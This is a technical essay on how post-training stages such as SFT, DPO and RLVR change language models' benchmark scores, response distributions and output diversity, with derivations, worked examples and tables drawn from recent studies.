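MMLU is the same in the second and last rows, but MATH differs by almost 9 points. The choice of pairs largely determined how much maths improved. The third row used a stronger judge model than before, but the average score over the whole test suite was no better than with the old data. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the models writing the responses had all become so good that the preferred and rejected responses differed little.

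The Olmo results show that DPO raised the maths score with a particular dataset, but not that a model gets better at maths by learning which replies people prefer. Tülu 3's recipe relied on an LLM judge's ratings of responses from many models, which is closer to the usual idea of preference training. Its 405B model lost 3.5 points on MATH at that stage.

### Training on the test task

The last stage, RLVR, is even more closely tied to the tests. The RLVR data that Lambert and colleagues published for Tülu 3 have three parts, built around GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH and IFEval. The 405B model's scores on all three rose at this stage, while its scores on BigBenchHard and two coding tests fell slightly.

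Olmo 3's Instruct models were trained on 64,000 maths problems during RLVR, including 20,000 from the training set of OMEGA, a benchmark also included in their reported results. Their instruction-following prompts used types of constraint from IFEval. Both teams filtered out training examples that overlapped with test questions, so the models were learning to answer the kinds of question in the tests rather than memorising the answers.

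Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave this practice its name. They don't regard it as cheating, since developers naturally want their models to be good at the tasks people evaluate. Their point is that it distorts comparisons. They tested 56 base models and fitted the accuracy $A$ of each one as

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon,$$

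where $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the level below which models only guess, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Fine-tuning helped the older models a lot and the newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

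A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised MMLU. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by the likelihood of each answer's text, and the newer models had no advantage when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options in the prompt and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models had an advantage about as large as on MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models were apparently better at the multiple-choice format.

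All 56 were base models, which matters for assigning scores to stages because a table of scores by stage partly reflects when developers chose to train on practice questions. If they do it during pretraining, the base model scores well and the later stages seem to add little, whereas the later stages seem to add a lot if developers save the practice for then.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, extended the argument to reasoning models. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various teams had fine-tuned for maths, which led it by an average of 27 points in published figures. They then gave every model, including the base, the same short course of reinforcement learning. The training started with one problem whose answer was known, then used the benchmark's own questions without the answer key,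 rewarding the answer that most of the model's attempts agreed on. After this training, the fine-tuned versions' lead almost disappeared.

In a check for overfitting, models trained on half of the questions scored nearly the same on the other half. The exceptions to the main result were the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which had learned from a much stronger model's worked solutions and kept a consistent lead.

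Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That is reasonable, but their remedy is itself a kind of reinforcement learning, and it greatly raised the base model's scores, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that pretraining determines them. It supports the idea that pretraining had already given the model most of what it needed, and that a small amount of later training was enough to turn this into correct answers.

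### The alignment tax

If alignment can raise benchmark scores, it can presumably lower them too, and so impose an alignment tax. (The 2026 paper of that name uses the phrase for a loss of variety in responses instead.)

Some scores in the stage tables fell at DPO, but the losses were small and scattered. Tülu lost 3.5 points on MATH, the 32B Think model lost 3.3 on IFEval, and the 7B Think model lost 2.0 on both MATH and IFEval. RLVR then raised each of these scores above its pre-DPO level. The main exception to this recovery is PopQA, where scores were lower after RLVR and no later stage restored them.

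Preference training can probably lower benchmark scores more than published models show, because developers choose checkpoints partly by those scores. Ettinger and colleagues tried different learning rates and amounts of preference data and kept the settings that did best. ZebraLogic and AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. A team that ignored benchmarks could easily train past the best point for some of them and see larger drops in those scores.

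*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to reduce the alignment tax by choosing preference pairs more carefully. It trains with DPO for three epochs (passes through the data), whereas Ettinger and colleagues stopped after one. Losses measured in such an experiment may not occur in a model whose developers tuned the amount of training.

Some recent evidence suggests that SFT lowers scores outside the trained subject more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved checkpoints during training. They gave some copies SFT on worked solutions to maths problems and others reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer. On six benchmarks outside maths, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while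 reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Using many solutions per problem for SFT instead of one didn't prevent the drop.

This almost reverses the usual account, in which SFT completes the model's abilities and reinforcement learning puts them at risk. A likely reason is that SFT trains the model to imitate text it wouldn't have written, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts and may disturb the rest of its behaviour less. The drop that Geng and colleagues saw after SFT on weaker models' responses fits this explanation.

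But the experiment differs greatly from how developers train real assistants. The SFT data contained only maths solutions, and training continued until the model stopped improving on them. Olmo 3's SFT data also cover chat, science, code and safety, which should preserve more of the model's other abilities. The reinforcement learning used RLVR directly on a base model, so the result isn't evidence about RLHF or DPO. It shows that narrow SFT can harm other abilities, at least in a small model.

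Putting alignment material into pretraining doesn't entirely avoid the loss in benchmark scores. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained this way, and later with DPO, scored 2 to 4 points lower on average than a comparison model. MMLU and IFEval scores hardly changed, and some of the losses were on reasoning tests such as PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations. The pretraining data was also ordered differently for some of the models, which could account for part of the difference.

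A large, general alignment tax seems unlikely when developers monitor a model's benchmark scores. Smaller losses on particular tests are common, and the training data strongly affects which stage causes them and how large they are.

### How much of the claim is left

Preference training leaves scores on tests of broad knowledge, such as MMLU, roughly unchanged from SFT. In the five open models above, DPO changed scores by −0.1 to +2.9 points. A change of nearly 3 points still matters on a leaderboard, where neighbouring models may be a point apart, but it is small compared with the changes in the same models' chat win rates.

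The claim fails for maths, logic puzzles and following exact instructions. Either DPO or RLVR can move these scores by 10 points or more, and RLVR is often used to do so. The weaker claim that pretraining limits how far later training can raise these scores may still hold.

Bansal and colleagues found that base models that more often solved a problem at least once in several attempts did better after reinforcement learning. They also found that adding 10 billion tokens of mostly maths and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

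It is not known how far this limit applies to the strongest models. Bansal and colleagues used models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and Ettinger and colleagues stopped their longest reinforcement learning run while scores were still rising because they ran out of computing power. A laboratory with more computing power may be able to improve the same base model considerably further.

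## How preference training reshapes the distribution of responses

A model's chat win rate can rise a great deal during preference training while its MMLU score hardly changes, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible response rather than having a single answer to a prompt. Preference training changes those probabilities. For the standard form of RLHF, we can calculate exactly when the new probabilities change accuracy.

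### The objective and its optimum

RLHF searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model replies to $x$ with $y$. The reward model gives the response a score $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and over responses that the model itself writes. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training, usually the SFT checkpoint. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it:

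$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward the new model must gain to justify moving away. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the objective has an exact solution:

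$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

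The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Actual training only approximates this, because every update to the model's parameters affects many responses at once.

DPO starts from the same solution. Rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of probabilities: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two things, gives the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the difference. Now put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and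 write $s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far a response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The average is over a fixed dataset of prompts, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The loss falls when the probability of $y_w$, divided by its probability under the reference model, rises relative to the same ratio for $y_l$.

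### Warmer answers with the same accuracy

Suppose a question has a right answer and the reference model can give only four responses. The reward model adds 2 for a warm tone and ignores correctness, and $\beta$ is 1. The probability of each warm response is then multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.39, and $Z$ is 4.19.

| Response | Before | Factor | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.072 |
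| Correct, warm | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.528 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| Wrong, warm | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.352 |

The share of warm responses rises from 50 to 88 percent, but accuracy stays at 60 percent. If a judge always picks the warmer response and tosses a coin when the tone is the same, the new model would beat the old one 69 percent of the time. A larger reward for warmth would raise the win rate further and still leave accuracy at 60 percent, because half of the old model's correct responses and half of its wrong ones are warm.

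### When a benchmark would notice

Now suppose the reference model tends to be warm when it is right, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 in the order of the table. It is still correct 60 percent of the time and warm 50 percent of the time, but the same reward, which does not depend on correctness, now raises accuracy to 75 percent. If the model instead tends to be warm when it is wrong (0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30), the reward lowers accuracy to 45 percent.

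Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying agreement with users' false beliefs, but their result holds for any property that a response either has or lacks. For correctness, it becomes

$$\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(c,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{correct}}-m_{\text{wrong}})}{Z}.$$

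Here $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the reference model's accuracy on the question, and the two $m$ terms are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its correct and wrong responses. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for what is $1/\beta$ here.) Accuracy changes only if these two averages differ. In the second example they are 5.26 and 2.60, so accuracy rises by 15 points.

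The term $p(1-p)$ is zero for a question that the model always or never answers correctly, and largest for one that it gets right half the time. This may partly explain why DPO moved Olmo 3's maths scores much more than its MMLU scores. A model might solve a hard maths problem in only some attempts, while its answers to a factual question vary less. The preference data probably mattered too, since Olmo 3's large-over-small pairs tied the reward to correctness.

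The amount of training can even reverse its effect on accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and every correct response has a reward of 1. One in ten wrong responses is an impressive bluff with a reward of 4, and the rest have a reward of 0. Correct responses therefore have the higher average reward. With $\beta=10$, which keeps the model close to the reference, accuracy rises to 61 percent. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 39 percent, because the exponential gives each bluff far more weight than a correct response.

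Whether the score reflects the change also depends on the scoring method. In the example where accuracy rose to 75 percent, the correct, warm response was the most likely both before and after training. An evaluator who scored only the most likely response would mark the model correct both times and miss the 15-point gain.

### Which words alignment changes

The example treats tone as a property of a whole response. Two studies from 2023 and 2024 examined where such changes occur within a response. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and preceding text, and recorded where it ranked the aligned model's chosen token.

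Of the tokens that the chat version of Llama-2-7b produced, 77.7 percent were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2 percent were in its top three. The rest were largely words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with parts of refusals. The two models differed most near the start of a response and seldom differed on words that carried facts. In one answer, for example, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first.

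This is good evidence that the base model already had most of the knowledge in the aligned model's answers, but weaker evidence that alignment changes little. The base model was always given the aligned model's preceding text, so the method doesn't show how far its answer would have diverged after an opening of its own. The method also compares ranks rather than probabilities. If alignment raises a top-ranked word from 40 to 95 percent, the word counts as unchanged, although the alternatives have almost disappeared. Two of the three aligned models were trained with SFT alone and showed much the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to preference training.

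Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, used the finding to steer base models without training them. They noticed that a base model is usually uncertain at the positions where alignment changes the token, so they let the base model generate text until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. A much smaller aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model contributes about 10 percent of the tokens.

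| Model | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70b (base) | 10.0 | 26.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 40.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama-2-70b, nudged by 7b-chat | 46.2 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 48.5 | 57.4 | 56.7 |

These results support the idea that the large base model already had most of the ability. They also show that style can matter for accuracy. In one maths problem, the base model gave a wrong answer straight away. When the small model supplied "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and got the answer right. Openings like "So, let's" are stylistic, but responses that begin this way are more often correct, so a change of style can change a score. Part of the gain probably came from format, because the base models received instructions without worked examples and often failed to follow the instructions.

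In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the Llama 3 70B base model wrote most of the text, and the 8B Instruct model supplied a word whenever the base model was uncertain. A few stylistic tokens were enough to narrow the base model's output to the range of continuations typical of aligned models. The opening words can therefore affect how much responses vary as well as how they sound.

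*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) limits the finding. It measured 24 features of style in four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found no statistically significant difference between the two types in how far their style diverged. It attributes the divergence to the pretraining objective, not to alignment. However, with only four pairs, the study could have missed a real difference. The models in a pair could also diverge by similar amounts in different ways.

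Reinforcement learning on reasoning also changes more than stylistic words like "Thank" and "However". *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) shifts the probabilities at few positions, but that these positions matter for solving the problem. Even at those positions, training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already candidates. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to models after SFT and after reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. GRPO shifted fewer tokens than SFT, and the tokens it shifted were tied to calculation and procedure. The comparison isn't quite even, because SFT ran for about 1,500 steps and GRPO for 190 at a lower learning rate. The starting models were also already instruction-tuned, so they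 had less assistant style left to learn.

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the token-shift studies suggest.

### A preference for typical text

The worked example assumed a reward for warmth. Another taste could affect almost every response. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare responses tend to favour familiar, predictable text, and call this typicality bias. They use a base model's log-probability to measure how typical a response is, and write the reward as

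$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the response really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad\gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

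If $\alpha$ is positive, then $\gamma$ is above 1, so common responses become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose a model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\gamma=2$ the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With $\gamma=5$ they become 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so the model mostly produces the first joke even though nobody rated it as funnier. This narrowing onto the most likely responses is called mode collapse.

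This kind of sharpening can leave a benchmark score unchanged. Raising every probability to the same power preserves the order, so an evaluator who ranks answer options by their summed log-likelihoods would record the same score.

The evidence for the bias comes mainly from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and found that the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. A response's chance of being rated more helpful than its rival rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality between them went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

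The direction of the effect is convincing, but some of the effect may not be bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may be more likely and more helpful. The estimates also don't give the value of $\gamma$ for a real model, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response.

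According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, since the bias is in the preferences themselves. But the same paper found that mode collapse isn't guaranteed. Depending on the model and the data, responses can also be more varied than the target.

### Asking for a distribution

If training has only reweighted the responses, the rarer ones should still be recoverable. Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method the paper is named after, is meant to recover them by asking the model for several responses with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. This should work because a collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, and the most typical reply to this request is a varied list.

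The experiments compared this with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list. Each cell below gives an automatic diversity score out of 100, based on how much the responses differ in meaning, followed by a human diversity rating from 1 to 4.

| Task | One response | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4; 1.90 | 18.3; 2.07 | 21.9; 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2; 2.74 | 29.6; 2.76 | 34.7; 3.06 |
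| Jokes | 30.0; 1.83 | 58.8; 2.93 | 62.5; 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list accounted for more than half of the gain in the automatic score on every task, and nearly 90 percent of it for jokes. But in the human ratings, the list made almost no difference for stories. An LLM judge rated the poems about the same under all the methods, although smaller models lost some quality when they had to produce several responses at once.

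The best evidence that stating probabilities adds something beyond listing answers comes from the prompt "Name a US state". The experiment compared the models' answers with how often each state appears as an answer in a large collection of web text. GPT-4.1's KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.54 when it gave single answers, 0.44 when it gave a plain list, and 0.14 when it stated probabilities. But the model may simply be able to estimate which states people mention most, which it could do without having kept the base model's distribution.

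*Verbalized Sampling* also tested Tülu 3 70B at different training stages. With ordinary prompts, the diversity score fell from 22.5 for the base model to 5.3 after DPO. Asking the model for probabilities raised it to about 15, roughly two-thirds of the base model's score. Some of the lost variety was therefore still available through a different prompt.

Later tests were less favourable to Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or slightly worse. On simple questions with a limit of 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8 percent with the plain request and 87.2 percent with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling.

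The evidence is firmer that a model can describe a distribution it doesn't follow. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models chose between options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94 percent of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the gap between the top option and the others exceeded 14 units of log-probability, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, can't realistically close a gap that large.

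### Ranking pairs and writing responses

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of human preference pairs. As the model moved away from the reference model, its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept rising, but the win rate of its responses against the reference model's peaked and then fell. This fall is contrary to DPO's derivation, which suggests that a model that learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones should also write better responses.

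Ranking held-out pairs is much like a benchmark, with the human choices as the answer key. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these pairs would have gotten worse responses than an earlier checkpoint produced.

He and colleagues also ran RLHF on the same data, using GRPO, and the reward score and win rate rose together over the whole range they tested. Longer training or a weaker reward model could still produce such a decline in RLHF. However, while the model was still close to the reference, DPO achieved higher win rates than RLHF at a similar KL divergence.

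He and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's training data. RLHF scores the model's current responses, although the reward model may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. DPO uses only the responses in its dataset, which the model may become less likely to write during training. Suppose the probability of the preferred response falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and that of the rejected one from 0.02 to 0.001. The loss goes down because the preferred response's probability fell by a smaller factor, but 0.029 of probability has moved to responses that no one compared, which could be worse than both.

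Yang and colleagues point out that the loss can also fall while the model still favours the rejected response. If the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, training might cut that ratio to about 14. With $\beta=1$, the loss on the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.13. The model now ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure, but it would still write the rejected response far more often.

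Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, suggest that DPO's equal weighting of tokens is a further cause. A bad opening can lower the quality of the rest of a response, but DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens with equal weight, so the first few words can have little effect on the total for a long response. They cut 1,000 pairs of responses short at different points and had models complete them. The difference in quality appeared early and then levelled off, which fits the finding that alignment shifts tokens most near the start.

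Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. For a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned with SFT on a public chat dataset, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate after DPO from 16.9 to 28.4. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the rate rose only from 78.4 to 79.7. Cutting the responses also removes any length difference within a pair, and the trained models wrote shorter answers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the corrected win rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 while the uncorrected one fell from 63.3 to 58.2. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from length rather than better openings.

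## Loss of variety among a model's responses

A benchmark that takes one response per question can't detect a loss of variety. Suppose an evaluator asks two models to name a prime number below 20. One always answers 7, and the other gives each of the eight correct answers equally often. Both score 100 percent. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the evaluator still sees only one response to each. To measure variety, researchers sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them.

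### Measures of variety

One common method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. For $K$ responses with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

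The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many different responses the set effectively contains. The evaluator puts the similarities in a $K\times K$ matrix, divides every entry by $K$, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

It equals 1 when all the responses are identical and $K$ when no two have anything in common.

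*The Alignment Tax* uses a cruder measure, the single-cluster rate. The evaluator sorts ten responses to each question into groups and reports the share of questions for which all ten fall into one group. Two responses go together if they share at least 40 percent of the two-character sequences found in either. Groups can also form through chains, so two quite different responses end up together if a third resembles both.

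Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time. For simplicity, two metaphors have a similarity of 1 if they use the same image and 0 otherwise.

| Responses | Mean distance | Vendi score | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rivers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three rivers, one thief | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Two rivers, two thieves | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| River, thief, wheel, mirror | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, three of the six pairs differ, so the mean distance is 0.50. The eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a Vendi score of $e^{0.562}$, or 1.75. Only the first row would count towards the single-cluster rate, which therefore misses any narrowing short of complete collapse.

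A Vendi score can be much lower than the number of different responses because it accounts for how similar they are. Sixteen different stories, each with a similarity of 0.8 to all the others, would score about 2.7.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed stage-by-stage measurements. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested moral questions. The checkpoints were the base model, three each from the Think and Instruct lines (after SFT, DPO and RLVR), and six "RL-Zero" models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. For the Think models, they removed the written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers.

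The table gives the change in mean pairwise distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | – | 93 |

Both full pipelines removed about two-thirds of the base model's variety, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the SFT data. Two models wrote the Think line's answers, and training on answers from two similar models leaves little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct line's answers came from a broader set of sources.

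This is a reasonable explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate the number of teachers. Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its 38 percent loss is a partial recovery from a 62 percent loss. The broader data may have caused the recovery, but any retraining might have had the same effect. The losses also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more variety than SFT on six of the 15 tasks, including both sets of competition maths problems. On stories, SFT removed 49 percent and DPO removed 9 percent.

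The RL-Zero models stayed close to the base model in quality as well as variety, which makes their 93 percent less impressive. They solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K maths problems at the first attempt, against 93 percent for the finished Think model. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always preserve variety. On GSM8K, the Instruct line's RLVR stage removed 37 percent of the base model's variety, more than undoing a gain of 21 percent at DPO.

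Stories show the conflict between quality and variety most clearly. The judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97 percent of comparisons, but the Vendi score for 16 stories on one prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A developer who looked only at the win rate would not see that someone asking for several story ideas would probably find them rather alike.

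The Think model's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A length-corrected measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the mean distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may only be due to the base model repeating itself within a story. Even so, a measure based on wording can miss a loss of variety in meaning, or even show an increase.

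Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step makes the Think models' answers alike, by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They conclude that removing the reasoning doesn't restore variety. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where the finished model's mean distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also became much worse, beating the reference summaries 12.5 percent of the time instead of 38.2 percent. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have been bad writing.

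### Why other measurements disagree

*The Alignment Tax* attributes the collapse to DPO instead. It tests successive checkpoints from the training of two models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The models are Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, whose final checkpoint was trained with RLVR as well as DPO.

| Chain and measure | Base | After SFT | Final |
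|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, single-cluster rate | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, mean groups per ten responses | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3, single-cluster rate | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3, mean groups per ten responses | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

The single-cluster rates come from very few questions, eight out of 200 for Zephyr (4.0 percent) and one for Tülu 3 (0.5 percent). The mean number of clusters uses all the questions. In Zephyr it fell about as much at SFT as at DPO, and in Tülu 3 it fell at SFT and then mostly recovered. The evidence that DPO causes the loss of variety therefore depends on counting only the questions where all responses fell into one cluster.

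The training recipe probably explains some of the difference between the chains. Zephyr's developers ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from one dataset, while Tülu 3's developers used preference data from several domains, corrected for response length, and added RLVR. But the two chains also have different base models, so the comparison can't show which of these choices mattered.

The measured loss of variety also depends heavily on response length and on how responses are grouped. *The Alignment Tax* capped responses at 40 tokens in its main experiments. When it raised the cap to 200 for Qwen3-14B on 50 questions, the single-cluster rate (the share of questions whose responses all fell into one cluster) dropped from 32 to 8 percent, partly because longer texts share a smaller proportion of their character sequences. Grouping by embeddings instead of characters raised the rate from 40 to 79 percent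 on the full set of 790 questions.

The single-cluster rate also depends on the embedding model and the threshold. With two embedding models, the rate for the same responses was 78 and 92 percent, and 14 and 52 percent under a stricter threshold. Their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated. *The Alignment Tax* treats this as independent confirmation, but it also means that the two models differed on which questions had collapsed. The rate is therefore useful for comparing checkpoints under identical settings, but not very useful as an absolute figure.

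A different test found that Tülu 3's responses to the same prompt were often similar. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) gave 100 open-ended prompts to Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models, at two sizes each, and sampled 50 responses to each prompt. After SFT, the mean cosine similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and many responses read like paraphrases of one another. DPO and RLVR raised the similarity only modestly. The comparison left out the base models because they need special prompts to answer coherently, so it doesn't show how much similarity SFT added.

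Other results suggest that preference training also reduces variety. For example, Tülu 3 70B had a low diversity score after DPO in the *Verbalized Sampling* experiments. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found that variety fell at every stage from base to RLVR in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute. It measured how predictable each response becomes when a language model has the previous ones as context, a method that doesn't depend on embeddings or a threshold. Evidently, both SFT and preference training can reduce variety.

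### What pretraining contributes

Fortier and colleagues argue that the convergence begins even earlier. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA's training set, plus 30 metaphors that taught the form "[topic] is a..." without using any of the topics or images they planned to test. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For four of the topics, one image was clearly the most common, and the model can't have copied it from the fine-tuning data.

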